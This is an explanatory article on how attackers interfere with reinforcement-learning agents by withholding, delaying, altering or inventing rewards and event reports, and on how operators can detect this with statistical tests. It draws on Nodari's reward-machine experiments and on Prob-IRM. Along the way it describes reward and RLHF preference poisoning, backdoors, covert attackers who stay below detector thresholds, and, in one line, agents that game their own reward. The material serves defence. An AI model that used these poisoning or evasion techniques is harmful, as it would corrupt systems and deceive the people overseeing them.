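# Detecting interference with a reinforcement-learning agent from missing or altered feedback

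## What feedback does a learning agent receive, and how can an attacker interfere with it?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error. It acts, receives signals in return, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward. Engineers use the method for game playing, robot control, autonomous driving and power grid management. The agent learns the results of its actions only through the signals it receives, so an attacker who can interfere with those signals can make it fail, or teach it behaviour its designers did not want, without touching its code.

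The attacker is an outsider. *Understanding the Limits of Poisoning Attacks in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes a man-in-the-middle attack, in which an adversary sits between the environment and the learner. An agent that games or rewrites its own reward is a different problem, and so is accidental malfunction. *Deceptive Reinforcement Learning Under Adversarial Manipulations on Cost Signals* (Huang and Zhu, 2019) distinguishes deliberate falsification from accidental corruption of rewards by sensor errors and software bugs. A detector must still account for malfunction, because broken equipment also produces missing and wrong signals.

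### A robot, a button and an object

Suppose a robot in a two-room building must press a button in one room to unlock a cabinet in the other, then fetch an object from the cabinet. At each step the robot takes an action, such as moving, pressing or grasping. The environment sends back an observation (a camera image) and a reward, which is 1 when the robot delivers the object and 0 otherwise.

The *state* is everything about the situation that matters for what happens next: where the robot stands, whether it holds the object, whether the cabinet is unlocked. An observation may show only part of this. The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the example of an image of a door, which could come from many different places in a maze. In the same way, the robot's camera cannot show from the far room whether the button press registered. For that the robot depends on an *event report*, a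 message that something relevant to its task has happened, here "button pressed". (Some systems feed such reports into a reward machine, a finite-state machine that tracks progress through the task and determines the reward.)

The *policy* is the rule by which the agent chooses an action. To improve it, the agent has to compare rewards that arrive at different times. It does this with a *discount factor*, γ, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for every step of waiting. With γ at 0.99, a final reward of 1 is worth 0.99¹⁵ ≈ 0.86 to an agent that needs 15 steps to reach it, and 0.84 to one that needs 17. The *value function* gives the total discounted reward the agent can expect from each state under its policy. The *Q-function*, Q(s, a), gives the expected total if the agent takes action a in state s and follows its policy afterwards.

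Every step then lets the agent check a prediction. Before acting, it predicted Q(s, a). Afterwards it has a reward r and a new state s′, whose value it can also estimate. The gap is the *temporal-difference error*, which Rojas and Lee (2026), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning and The Tale of Two Temporal Difference Errors*, trace to work by Sutton in 1988. In Q-learning, a standard algorithm, it is

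δ = r + γ · max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a),

where the maximum runs over the actions a′ available in the new state. In the plainer terms of artint.info's *13.3 Temporal Differences*, the error is how different a new value is from the old prediction. The algorithm moves the old prediction by a fraction α of this error.

Suppose the trained robot is about to hand over the object and predicts 1. If the reward of 1 arrives and the task ends, the error is 1 + 0 − 1 = 0. If the reward goes missing and the software records a 0, the error is 0 + 0 − 1 = −1.

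When the agent keeps its values in a table, δ equals the change in the prediction divided by α. Rojas and Lee show that the two quantities differ in neural networks, and that the difference grows as the network becomes more nonlinear. An operator who logs "the TD error" therefore needs to know which of the two the software computes.

### Where a signal can go wrong

A signal passes through several places before the agent learns from it or acts on it. Huang, Huang and Zhu (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning for Feedback-Enabled Cyber Resilience*, sort attacks into those on rewards, sensing and actuators (the motors and switches that carry out commands). Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, add the environment and the policy as targets. For feedback to the robot, the places that matter are the camera, the event detector that turns raw readings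 into "button pressed", the channel that carries the reward, and the stored records from which the robot later learns.

An attack at one of these places can also affect another. Huang and Zhu point out that if a drone's reward depends on its GPS-measured distance from a destination, false GPS signals also produce false rewards.

An attacker can interfere with stored records long after they were made. Many agents keep past steps in a *replay buffer* and train on them repeatedly, while others learn entirely from data that someone else collected. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) describes an attack on the second kind of data, in this case stored human preferences.

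At any of these places, an attacker can do four things to a signal.

| Interference | In the robot's case |
| --- | --- |
| Withholding | The robot presses the button and no report arrives |
| Delaying | The reward for a delivery arrives some steps late, next to an unrelated action |
| Altering | A delivery pays 0.2 instead of 1 |
| Inventing | A "button pressed" report arrives although nobody has pressed anything |

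Withholding a signal is also called *suppression*. *Adversarial Attacks to Reward Machine-based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) calls it a blinding attack when the signal is an event report. An attacker can use crude means, such as jamming a radio channel or dazzling a vehicle's cameras with a laser. Even so, Huang and colleagues found in 2021 that most research dealt with falsified values and very little with blocked ones.

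Delay can ruin what an agent learns, though it looks like the mildest of the four because every number the agent receives is genuine. *Reward Delay Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Sarkar, Feng and colleagues, 2022) tests an attacker who controls the scheduler, the software that decides which computation runs when. The attacker can hold a reward back for a limited number of steps, swap it with another or drop it, but can't change its value. Even naive versions of the attack were highly successful against deep Q-learning agents on the Atari games Pong and Breakout. The paper also considers an agent with secure time stamps, which expose any reward that arrives out of order. The attack was nearly as effective in this case, even though the attacker had to keep the rewards in order and could only drop them or shift them later.

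Attackers also differ in how much feedback they tamper with and how much they know. The *tampering rate* is the share of feedback signals that an attacker changes or removes. Huang and Zhu's scale of attacker knowledge runs from an omniscient attacker, who knows how the environment works and the true cost of every action in every state, to a blind one, who has no information.

### During training and after it

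An attack during training changes what the agent learns. Suppose the attacker withholds the reward for every delivery, and each update moves the robot's prediction a tenth of the way to zero (α = 0.1). The predicted value of handing over the object falls from 1 to 0.9, then to 0.81, and after twenty deliveries it is about 0.12. When the attack ends, the robot still has to relearn that deliveries are rewarded. Changing rewards to alter what an agent learns is called *reward poisoning*. An attacker who wants to hide the damage can plant a *backdoor*, behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is present.

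An *observation attack* on a trained agent changes what the agent does now without changing its policy. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (Schott, Delas and colleagues, 2024) explains that such an attack does not affect the true state of the world. The cabinet stays locked whatever the camera shows, and the attack matters only at steps where the false picture changes the agent's decision. The paper does not consider altered rewards for a trained agent, because it treats the reward function as used only in training.

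That is true of an agent that has stopped learning, but some agents keep adapting after training by reading a record of their recent experience. *Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks* (2025) studies such agents, which false rewards can mislead long after training. A false reward can do harm even when it makes the right choice look better. In one illustrated run, the attacker added 1 to the reward at a goal worth 2. The agent had never met a reward of 3 in pretraining, and it settled in a low-reward state instead of staying at the goal.

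An attacker can also interfere during testing, between training and use, when the operator measures whether the policy is good enough. Huang and colleagues note that sensing attacks at this stage can produce a false evaluation, in which case a bad policy may go into service with a good score.

### Withstanding an attack and noticing one

An agent is robust if it performs acceptably despite interference. A system can have a robust agent without having a detector that alerts somebody to the interference, and it can have a detector without a robust agent.

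Robustness may be enough against small disturbances. Huang and Zhu, who work with costs rather than rewards, proved that in Q-learning, if an attacker changes the costs by at most δ, and consistently for each state and action, the learned Q-values change by at most δ/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. This bound is weaker for far-sighted agents, since at γ = 0.99 the Q-values may change by up to 100 times δ. Huang and Zhu also found a region around the true costs within which no falsification can lead the agent to the attacker's chosen policy.

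Making an agent robust also reduces its performance. The usual method is adversarial training, in which the agent is trained against worst-case disturbances. Schott and colleagues warn that if designers allow too wide a range of disturbances, the agent moves towards a useless policy that gives every action the same probability. Franzmeyer, McAleer and colleagues (2022) found in *Illusory Attacks* that robust policies can fail when the attacker is allowed to make large changes to observations. They recommend detecting the intrusion first and then responding to it, as network security already does.

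An operator who detects interference can do things that a robust policy cannot, such as stopping the robot, switching to another channel, discarding the poisoned records or looking for the intruder. The agent can also skip suspicious observations, though Schott and colleagues restrict this to settings where it need not act on every observation. Because every detector takes time to raise an alarm, the operator has good reason to want a robust policy as well, to limit the damage until then.

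Whether an attack is noticed depends partly on who is checking for it. Franzmeyer and colleagues assume that the victim agent tests for an attacker using only its own history of actions and feedback. *Vulnerability-Aware Poisoning Mechanism for Online RL with Unknown Dynamics* (2020) leaves out attacks that rewrite the actions in a learner's buffer, because the learner chose those actions and can easily detect a change. The learner can't check states and rewards this way because they come from outside.

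The operator may have more information than the robot, such as a counter on the button, the event detector's log of sent messages, and the written reward rule. Suppose the attacker changes the reward for every delivery to 0.2. Huang and Zhu call this type of attack stealthy because the same action in the same state always produces the same false signal. A robot that has only ever received these rewards will find no contradiction in its history. An operator who compares the rewards with the written rule will find the fault at once, unless the attacker has also compromised the operator's records.

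### Detection as a statistical test

The agent and its operator must both decide whether an attacker is interfering, but they have different evidence. The *null hypothesis* is that nobody is interfering and ordinary noise and faults explain the record. The alternative is that an attacker is interfering. A detector raises a *false alarm* if it reports an attack when there is none, and the probability of this is its *false alarm rate*. It *misses* an attack if it fails to report one. When both hypotheses specify the probability of every possible record, the best rule compares the ratio of the observed record's two probabilities with a threshold. A stricter threshold means fewer false alarms and more missed attacks. The rule is a classical result of Neyman and Pearson, and Franzmeyer and colleagues build on it.

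An operator who monitors a robot for months must decide at every step whether to raise an alarm, so timing also matters. *Detection delay* is the time from the start of the attack to the alarm. A monitor that never stops will eventually raise a false alarm, so *Quickest Change Detection* (Veeravalli and Banerjee, 2012) measures the mean time until that happens and calls its reciprocal the false alarm rate. In the paper's example, random noise with standard deviation 1 has a mean that shifts from 0 to 0.1 at step 500. The change isn't visible in a plot of the data, but the paper's algorithm detects it at about step 1,000, a delay of about 500 observations.

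How long detection takes depends on how different the feedback looks under attack. The usual measure is the *KL divergence* (after Kullback and Leibler): how much evidence one sample gives, on average, for telling two probability distributions apart. For a yes/no event that has probability q under attack and p in normal operation, it is

D(q ‖ p) = q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)).

Each logarithm measures how much evidence for an attack one of the two outcomes provides, in units called nats. The formula averages these values, weighting each by how often its outcome occurs under attack. The result is never negative, and it is zero only if q and p are equal.

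Suppose 95% of the robot's button presses normally produce a report, because the radio link loses the rest, and an attacker lowers this to 80%. A missing report is now four times as likely, so each one contributes ln 4 ≈ 1.39 nats of evidence for an attack. Each report that arrives contributes −0.17 nats, which is slight evidence against one. During the attack, the average is 0.8 × (−0.17) + 0.2 × 1.39, or about 0.14 nats per press. This is the KL divergence D(0.8 ‖ 0.95), whereas the reverse, D(0.95 ‖ 0.8), is only 0.094 nats. Franzmeyer and colleagues put normal operation first, while research on change detection puts the attack first.

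A classical bound by Lorden relates the divergence D to the time needed to detect an attack. If the operator wants an average of T observations between false alarms, then for large T even the best detector needs about ln T divided by D observations after the attack begins. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) explains that a detector must gather ln T nats before raising an alarm, and each observation supplies D nats. For one false alarm in 10,000 presses, ln T is 9.2, and the robot's operator needs about 66 presses to notice the attack. If the attacker lowers the share of reports only to 93%, each press supplies 0.0038 nats and the operator needs around 2,400 presses.

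These figures are optimistic because they assume independent observations, a detector given both probabilities, and an attacker who does not adapt. An operator seldom knows in advance what an attack will look like. *Quickest Change Detection in Discrete-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary* (Ramtin, Nain and Towsley, 2026) shows that an attacker who knows T can make the change so slight that the delay grows in proportion to T instead of its logarithm. The operator can improve detection most by raising p, the share of reports that arrive when nobody interferes. If the channel never loses a report by itself, p is 1, the divergence is infinite, and one missing report is enough to rule out normal operation.

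## What happens to an agent when task events are hidden from it?

The robot in the two-room building can't see from the cabinet whether its button press registered, so it needs a memory of what has happened. A *reward machine* can supply this memory, which changes only when event reports arrive. An attacker who withholds reports can therefore leave the agent working from an outdated record of its task.

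### How a reward machine keeps track of a task

A reward machine consists of a list of states, one for each stage of the task, and a table of the events that lead from one state to another. Toro Icarte and colleagues introduced the idea in 2018. Lorenzo Nodari's 2023 master's thesis, *Adversarial Attacks to Reward Machine-based Reinforcement Learning*, explains it with a game called Cookie World. The map has a hallway and three rooms, and the agent sees only the room it is in. The agent must press a button in one room to make a cookie appear in one of the other two, chosen at random. It must then find the cookie and eat it for a reward of 1. If it presses the button again, a new cookie replaces the old one and is also placed at random.

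| State | What the machine records | What moves it on |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | The agent still has to press the button | "Button pressed" leads to state 1 |
| 1 | A cookie exists, but its place is unknown | A report from the north or south room, with or without a cookie, leads to state 2 or 3 |
| 2 | The cookie is in the north room | "Cookie eaten" leads to state 4 |
| 3 | The cookie is in the south room | "Cookie eaten" leads to state 4 |
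| 4 | The task is over | |

A *labelling function* turns raw experience into events. *Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments* (2024) defines it as a mapping from a step in the environment (old state, action, new state) to the set of statements that are true of that step. On a real robot, it might be an image-recognition program. Nodari points out that it could run separately from the rest of the agent, or even on a remote server, in which case an attacker may be able to reach the channel that carries its reports.

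In each step of the game, the agent sees an observation o, takes an action a and sees a new observation o′. The labelling function L produces a set of events, σ = L(o, a, o′). The machine looks up its current state u and the events σ in its tables, which give the new state u′ and the reward. The agent chooses its next action based on both o′ and u′.

In Cookie World, the labelling function sends a report at every step. The report always includes the room number. It also includes any button or cookie in the room, and shows whether the agent has just pressed the button or eaten the cookie.

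A reward machine helps the agent by storing information about past events. Agents with a reward machine could learn these tasks in a reasonable number of steps, while standard learning algorithms with a general-purpose neural memory could not. But all the information the machine stores comes from the labelling function, so its record can be wrong if that function misses or misreports an event.

### What one lost report does

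If the agent presses the button and a cookie appears in the south room, but the report "button pressed" never arrives, the machine stays in state 0. Nodari's agents have a separate neural network for each machine state, so the agent keeps using the network it trained for finding and pressing the button. It has no reason to look for the cookie, and it can't tell from the button room that the recorded state is wrong, because the room looks the same before and after the press.

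Nodari defines suppression, or "blinding", as replacing a report with a subset of itself, which may be empty. Blinding belongs to a wider class of attacks in which the attacker can substitute any events. False events are more powerful in principle, but Nodari notes that those that fit no transition in the machine only create noise, which could reveal the attacker.

In Cookie World, blinding can move the machine to a wrong state. This is worse than stopping it from moving, which is the only effect blinding can have according to Nodari. In state 1, a report from the south room that mentions no cookie moves the machine to "the cookie is in the north room". If the true report is "south room, cookie" and "cookie" is hidden, the machine makes this move even though the cookie is in the south room. The shortened report looks normal because the agent receives the same one whenever the south room really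 is empty.

### Three worlds and their agents

To Nodari's knowledge, the thesis was the first to study the security of reward machine agents. It uses Cookie World and two other games on the same map.

In Keys World, the agent has to reach a goal behind two closed doors. There are two keys, either one each in the north and south rooms or both in the same room, and the agent can carry only one at a time. In Symbol World, one room displays one of nine possible instructions, such as "collect symbol a in the north room". The agent receives a reward of 1 for collecting the right symbol. If it collects a wrong one, it receives a reward of -1 and the episode ends.

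Nodari trained twenty agents for each world with deep Q-learning, ten of them with *reward shaping*, which adds small rewards whenever the reward machine moves closer to the end of the task. The interference began only after training. Each agent then played 1,000 episodes of at most 500 steps, and each move had a 10% chance of going in a random direction.

Without interference, every agent in the comparison completed its task every time. However, the unshaped group for Keys World consists of a single agent, so its figures could be atypical. Nodari discarded the other nine, most of which had learned to walk into a wall in parts of the hallway because random moves had always freed them during training.

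### Random loss

Nodari first removed all or part of randomly chosen reports, at rates from 1% to 50%, and in another test replaced reports with random events for comparison. The table gives results for agents trained without shaping.

| | Cookie World | Keys World (one agent) | Symbol World |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Failures with 10% of reports cut | 1.5% | 10.3% | 0% |
| Failures with 50% of reports cut | 11.7% | 59.1% | 0% |
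| Failures with 50% of reports replaced | 54.8% | 80.9% | 7.1% |
| Steps per success, normally | 35.8 | 65.0 | 18.6 |
| Steps per success with 50% cut | 43.3 | 110.2 | 22.3 |

The differences between the worlds probably come from how often a report repeats. In Symbol World the agent depends on one piece of information, the instruction, and receives it at every step it spends in the room that displays it. If one copy is lost, the next puts the machine in the right state, and further losses hardly matter. In Keys World the agent has to follow a longer chain of events and keep track of where the keys are throughout.

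Reward shaping made almost no difference here. With half the reports removed, agents with reward shaping failed 11.9% of the time in Cookie World and 63.6% of the time in Keys World.

Random loss also slowed the agents that still succeeded. The Keys World agent needed 70% more steps, so an operator who logs completion times could have noticed a problem well before counting failures.

In Symbol World at least, the way an agent fails can also show whether reports are being invented or withheld. When random events replaced reports, the agents that failed did so by collecting the wrong symbol, at about the speed of a normal success, because they had followed a false instruction. When Nodari later withheld particular reports, the failing agents wandered without collecting anything until they reached the 500-step limit.

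### When the same report disappears every time

In other tests, Nodari withheld either one kind of report or the reports that would trigger one chosen transition in the machine. Nodari hid every such report in some tests and only the first consecutive series in others. The tampering rates in the table are out of all the reports in an episode.

| Hidden reports | Failures (tampering rate), no shaping | Failures (tampering rate), with shaping |
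| --- | --- | --- |
| Cookie World: every report of an empty room | 80% (88.9%) | 20.5% (58.4%) |
| Cookie World: every button press | 100% (73.4%) | 100% (93.0%) |
| Cookie World: first button press only | 0% (2.7%) | 0% (2.7%) |
| Keys World: one transition, every time | 100% (63.9%), one agent | 57.3% (85.9%) |
| Keys World: one transition, first time only | 66.4% (0.19%), one agent | 4.3% (0.82%) |
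| Symbol World: one transition, every time | 11.6% (73.2%) | 11.5% (76.9%) |

In Cookie World, no agent failed when Nodari hid only the first button press. The machine was still in state 0, so the agent moved away, came back and pressed again. The second press produced a new cookie and was reported, so the record matched the world again. The agents recovered without detecting anything, because their ordinary policy for state 0 happened to repeat the press, and the press could be repeated without harm. When Nodari hid every press, the same policy kept them at the button until time ran out.

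Keys World may give the agent fewer chances to recover from a missed event. An agent that has picked up a key and used it on a door can't pick up that key again, so if the machine missed the pickup, the agent may be unable to trigger the report again. In an episode that runs to the 500-step limit, 0.2% of the reports is a single report, so one missing report could be enough to ruin the episode.

This is the most alarming result in the thesis and the least certain. It comes from the one surviving unshaped agent. The failure rate was exactly 66.4% in all eight versions of the test that hid only one run of reports, including versions that skipped each opportunity to hide reports with a probability of up to 70%. If the hidden report caused the failures, skipping some opportunities should have lowered the rate at least slightly. The figure may partly reflect a peculiarity of that agent.

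The ten shaped agents failed only 4.3% of the time under the same kind of suppression. Nodari credits reward shaping and suggests that it may shorten the time during which an attacker can do harm. But the comparison includes only one unshaped agent, so the difference could also come from that agent's policy. The evidence from Cookie World is stronger because it compares ten agents with shaping to ten without. When empty-room reports were hidden, shaping cut the failure rate from 80% to 20.5%, but it did not help agents that never received a button report.

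Hiding one transition again had little effect in Symbol World, because each transition in its machine belongs to one of the nine instructions and so can affect only about one episode in nine, or 11%. Hiding every report of an empty room, however, caused 70% of unshaped agents' episodes to fail there, so Nodari is wrong to extend this explanation to every kind of suppression in Symbol World.

Suppressing reports can disable an agent even when its record of the task is correct. In Keys World, hiding the empty-room reports kept the agent in the hallway, where it starts, for all 500 steps. Nothing had happened yet, so the reward machine, which keeps that record, was in the correct state the whole time. The agent probably stayed there because its neural network also used the reports directly as input and had never received a blank one in training.

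### Tampering rate as a stand-in for detection

Nodari ran no detector in any of these experiments. The thesis uses the tampering rate as an estimate of how detectable an attack is, and combines it with the failure rate in an impact score:

impact = 0.5 · √(failure rate) / (tampering rate + 0.5).

Nodari derives the constant 0.5 by assuming that an attack with a 20% tampering rate has a 50% chance of being caught, and calls this assumption arbitrary. By this score, the Keys World attack, with a 0.19% tampering rate, is about twice as effective (0.81) as hiding every button press in Cookie World (0.41).

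Random loss on a noisy channel is easier to notice when there is more of it. But the tampering rate has three serious problems as a general measure of how easy tampering is to notice.

How strongly a missing report suggests interference depends on how reliable the channel is. If a channel accidentally loses 5% of its reports, a 500-step episode with one report per step will lack about 25 of them anyway, so one more won't stand out. On a lossless channel, a single missing report would be conclusive evidence of interference, provided that the receiver can tell it is missing, for example because the messages are numbered.

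The attack rate, meaning the share of steps on which the attacker intervenes, also depends on what the agent does. Hiding every button press gave a rate of 73.4%, or about 367 presses per 500-step episode, because the agents kept pressing. With shaping, the rate rose to 93%, or about 465 presses. The shaped agents failed just as often, and the higher rate may mean only that they pressed the button more. Nodari counts it as greater robustness because the attacker had to intervene more often.

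Finally, the rate doesn't reflect what the reports contain. Every genuine report in these worlds includes a room number, so blank reports never occur normally. A one-line check for blank reports would have caught the removal of empty-room reports at the first step, whether the attacker went on to hide 1% of them or all of them. The same check would miss an attacker who deleted only "cookie" from "south room, cookie", because "south room" is still a valid report.

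An operator could also detect some of this interference from the agents' behaviour. Anyone who compared the button's own counter with the agent's log would see several hundred presses and no reports. An agent that spends 500 steps in a hallway would also stand out when the whole task normally takes 65. But completion times would not have exposed the hidden empty-room reports. Nodari found that agents that succeeded despite that attack took no longer than usual, so an average over successful episodes would look normal.

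Nodari's attacker wanted only to make the agent fail, and an operator will notice a failure rate that jumps from 0 to 66%. It is harder to tell whether a faulty sensor or an attacker is responsible. For that, the operator needs to analyze which reports are missing as well as how many.

### Agents that hold a probability for each task state

The agents in these experiments assumed that every reported event had happened and that nothing had happened when no event was reported. Parać, Nodari and colleagues (2024) dropped that assumption in *Learning Robust Reward Machines from Noisy Labels*. Their method, Prob-IRM, learns a reward machine from unreliable event reports while training the agent. Parac, Nodari and colleagues (2026) extended it to neural-network policies and environments with continuous movement in *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments*.

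An agent trained with Prob-IRM doesn't commit itself to one machine state. It keeps a *belief*, which is a probability for each state. At every step it works out how likely each possible set of events is, given what its sensors detected, and shifts probability along the machine's transitions accordingly:

new belief in u′ = sum of (old belief in u) × (probability of events σ),

where the sum runs over every pair of u and σ that leads to u′.

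Parac and colleagues give an example in which an agent must fetch coffee and take it to an office. Two of the 108 squares on the map have a coffee machine, and the coffee sensor is right 99% of the time, whether or not there is coffee. When the sensor fires, Bayes' rule gives only a 65% probability that the agent has found coffee, because false alarms from the other squares are about half as common as true detections. The agent's policy receives this belief as 65% "has coffee" and 35% "still needs coffee", and the agent can learn how to act when it is uncertain.

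This helps with false reports more than with missing ones. If the sensor reports nothing while the agent stands at the coffee machine, the same calculation gives a probability of 0.0002 that there is coffee. The starting probability is the share of squares with a coffee machine, and it ignores where the agent is and what it has just done. An attacker who silences the sensor can therefore keep the agent's belief almost entirely on "still needs coffee".

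An agent could do better if the calculation included its own actions. Suppose the robot's button registers nine presses out of ten, and the channel loses 5% of reports but never invents any. After a press with no report, the probability that the press registered is

0.9 × 0.05 / (0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1) ≈ 0.31.

That is high enough to make checking the cabinet worthwhile. But if an attacker is blocking every report, the lack of a report carries no information, and the true probability is still 0.9. The belief is only as accurate as the assumed error rates, which Prob-IRM does not update from experience.

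Repeated readings also cause errors, because the belief update treats each one as new evidence even when the agent hasn't moved. In the coffee example, three identical readings on the same square raise the belief in "has coffee" from 0.65 to 0.88 and then to 0.96, although the agent learns nothing after the first. A stuck or falsified sensor could presumably produce near-certainty in the same way. According to Parac and colleagues, *Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments* deals with this by training a network to recognise related readings, but the training requires perfect reports.

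### What Prob-IRM does with a history it can't explain

Prob-IRM comes close to having an alarm. It assumes that the agent always learns for certain how an episode ended: in success, in failure or unfinished. A human supervisor might provide this information. At the end of each episode, the method compares the true outcome with the agent's belief and computes an error,

error = −ln(probability the belief gave to the true outcome).

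If the predicted probability of "unfinished" was 0.9999 and the episode was unfinished, the error is almost zero. If the task succeeded but the predicted probability of success was 0.01 because the relevant reports never arrived, the error is 4.6. Parac and colleagues set the threshold for the average error at 0.6, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.55 for the true outcome.

Above that threshold, Prob-IRM treats its reward machine as wrong and tries to learn another. It draws ten possible event histories from each uncertain one and passes them to a logic-learning program, which looks for a simple machine that explains most of them. Histories that a candidate machine doesn't explain count against it in proportion to how common they are. If the program finds a machine that scores better than the old one, the agent adopts it and trains a new policy from scratch.

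This is sensible when the sensor is noisy but no one has tampered with it, but it could destroy the evidence when an attacker is hiding events. If the attacker hides a few reports, the resulting histories are rare, and the learner can treat them as noise. If the attacker hides every button press during training, the successful histories contain a cookie but no button, and the simplest machine that fits them leaves the button out. The error then falls because the new machine agrees with the falsified record. Parac and colleagues describe a similar failure without an attacker. When the agent can reach the office only after visiting the coffee machine, Prob-IRM learns a machine that includes the office but omits the coffee, because that shorter description fits every success it has seen.

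An operator could instead log the same error and investigate any sudden rise before the agent relearns anything. This would work only if the outcome arrives by a route the attacker doesn't control. The operator would also learn little about the cause, since a wrong machine, a worn sensor and an attacker can all raise the error.

The method works well against ordinary sensor noise. When the sensor for a task's first event was right 80% or 90% of the time, Prob-IRM nearly matched agents that had a correct, handmade reward machine. The exception was the hardest task, visiting four places in order, where performance fell at 80%. An earlier method that treated every sensor report as correct did well on most tasks with perfect sensors but much worse with noisy ones. When all the sensors were 80% reliable, Prob-IRM's performance began to slip at sequences of four places and collapsed at five, because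 error-free histories became too rare to learn from.

These sensors erred at random, and how well an agent copes with random errors is a poor guide to how well it would cope with a deliberate attack. In Nodari's Cookie World, agents succeeded nearly nine times out of ten when half their reports were lost at random, but failed every time when the missing report was always the button press. Neither Prob-IRM paper includes an attacker or a detector, and no one appears to have published a test of a detector on suppressed event reports since Nodari's thesis, so the only figure for how often such an attack would be caught is still the 50% that Nodari assumed.

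## Which patterns of missing feedback point to an attacker?

To find the cause of missing feedback, an operator can look at which reports are missing, where and when they went missing, and whether the remaining reports are consistent with each other. But every suspicious pattern also has an innocent explanation, so the operator needs a check that gives different results for a fault and an attack.

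### A raised loss rate

Suppose the robot's link normally loses 2% of its event reports, and the operator wants to know whether the loss rate has risen to 5%. The reports are numbered, so the operator can tell when one is missing. The *sequential likelihood-ratio test*, which Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s, lets the operator decide as soon as the evidence is strong enough, without fixing a sample size in advance.

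The operator keeps a running score that starts at zero. Each missing report adds ln(0.05/0.02) ≈ 0.92, because a loss is 2.5 times as likely at the higher rate. Each report that arrives subtracts ln(0.98/0.95) ≈ 0.031. The operator raises an alarm if the score reaches ln(1/0.01) ≈ 4.6, which keeps the probability of a false alarm at or below 1%.

At a loss rate of 5%, the score rises by an average of 0.0163 per event, which is the KL divergence D(0.05 ‖ 0.02), so the alarm comes after about 4.6/0.0163 ≈ 280 events. At the normal rate, the score falls by about 0.012 per event. The operator can also set a lower limit and, if the score reaches it, stop and conclude that nothing has changed.

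This alarm shows only that more reports are going missing. A weak battery, a new machine on the same radio frequency or a longer distance to the base station could raise the loss rate to 5%. Such faults should affect everything on the link, so the operator can check whether messages that an attacker has no reason to touch, such as battery readings, are also going missing. The receiver can also use the signal quality at the start of the packets that arrive to estimate how many should get through. If far fewer get through, a weak signal isn't the cause, and somebody may be jamming the link.

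### Loss concentrated on one kind of event

Suppose an attacker hides every "button pressed" report, and these make up 5% of all reports. The link still loses 2% of the others, so the overall loss rate rises to 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.02 = 6.9%. The operator will notice the attack much sooner by testing each kind of report separately than by testing the overall rate.

| Interference | What the operator tests | Events until the alarm |
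| --- | --- | --- |
| Loss of all reports rises to 5% | Overall loss rate | About 280 |
| Every report of one kind vanishes | Overall loss rate | About 120 |
| Every report of one kind vanishes | Loss rate of each kind | About 40 |

The test by kind compares the hypothesis that 2% of button reports go missing with the hypothesis that all of them do. Each missing report adds ln(1/0.02) ≈ 3.9 to the score, so the second takes it past the threshold of 4.6. Two button reports are due in about 40 events. The operator can test every kind of report without guessing which one an attacker will choose. With 20 kinds, the probability that any of them loses its first two reports by accident is below 20 × 0.02² = 0.8%.

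Over a long deployment, this rule will still cause false alarms. A link with 2% random loss drops two consecutive reports of the same kind about once in 2,550 reports. If the operator waits for a third consecutive missing report, the rate falls to about once in 128,000, but detection takes about 60 events instead of 40.

Innocent faults can also stop reports of one kind of event. The button may have a dirty contact, an image classifier may fail to recognise one object in new lighting, or a software update may have renamed an event. To locate the fault, the operator can press the button by hand and compare the event detector's log with what the robot received. If the log contains no report, the problem is in the button or the detector. If the detector sent a report that the robot never received, something on the route is discarding it. Poor reception can't single out "button pressed" from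 other messages of the same length sent from the same place, but software on the route can if somebody has misconfigured a filter or an attacker controls the software.

### When nobody knows that a report was due

The figure of 40 events applies only if the operator knows that each missing report was due. Without numbered messages or some other record, the operator sees only that no report of an event has arrived for a while, and must judge whether the gap is unusual from how often such reports normally arrive.

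If an event normally appears in a fraction f of episodes, and the episodes are independent, the probability that it is absent from n episodes in a row by chance is (1 − f)ⁿ. For an event seen in 90% of episodes, the probability of three absences in a row is 0.1³ = 0.001. An event seen in only 10% of episodes would have to be absent from 66 in a row before the probability fell that low.

In *Adversarial Attacks to Reward Machine-based Reinforcement Learning*, Nodari used the same two frequencies to explain how an attacker might choose a target. An attacker who targeted the rarer event would have nothing to hide in nine out of ten episodes, so Nodari's selection rule ranks events by how many episodes they occur in, starting with the most common. This helps the defender, who can notice that a common event is missing sooner than a rare one.

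The operator can detect the loss of rarer events sooner by taking the agent's actions into account. An event that occurs in only 10% of episodes may follow one particular action almost every time. If the robot's button registers nine presses out of ten and the link loses 2% of reports, a press normally goes unreported with probability 1 − 0.9 × 0.98 ≈ 0.12. The probability of three unreported presses in a row is about 0.0016, and all three could happen in one episode. But this calculation again assumes that failures are independent, and a stuck button will fail every time.

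An event can also disappear because the agent has changed. A robot that is still learning may find a route that avoids the event. The operator can test this by running a saved earlier version of the policy. If the event comes back, the robot's new behaviour explains the absence; otherwise, the cause is in the building, the sensor or the channel.

### Loss that depends on the agent's situation

Reports may go missing only in certain places or at certain stages of a task. *Missing Data Multiple Imputation for Tabular Q-Learning in Online RL* (2025) points out that in reinforcement learning, whether data goes missing may depend on a long history of states, actions and rewards. An attacker who wants to do the most damage with the least interference might wait to interfere until the robot is about to succeed.

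Faults can produce a similar pattern. A thick wall may block the signal in one room, the robot's arm may cover a sensor whenever it grasps something, and a battery may run low towards the end of every episode. Because the robot always does the last part of its task in the same place, ordinary records may not show whether the place or the stage of the task is causing the missing feedback.

The operator can tell the two causes apart by sending the robot to the cabinet both with and without pressing the button first. A wall would block the signal in both cases, so if reports disappear only after a press, the location can't be the cause. Carrying an object could itself disturb the signal, so if losses begin when the robot picks something up, the operator would need to run a similar test with a dummy object before blaming an attacker.

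### Long unbroken runs

If a link loses each report independently with 2% probability, the chance of losing the next three is 8 in a million. But real links often lose messages in bursts, for example when somebody closes a metal door. Suppose the overall loss rate is still 2%, but half of all losses are followed by another. The chance of losing the next three reports is then 0.02 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5%, which is 625 times higher. An operator who assumed independent losses would get regular false alarms.

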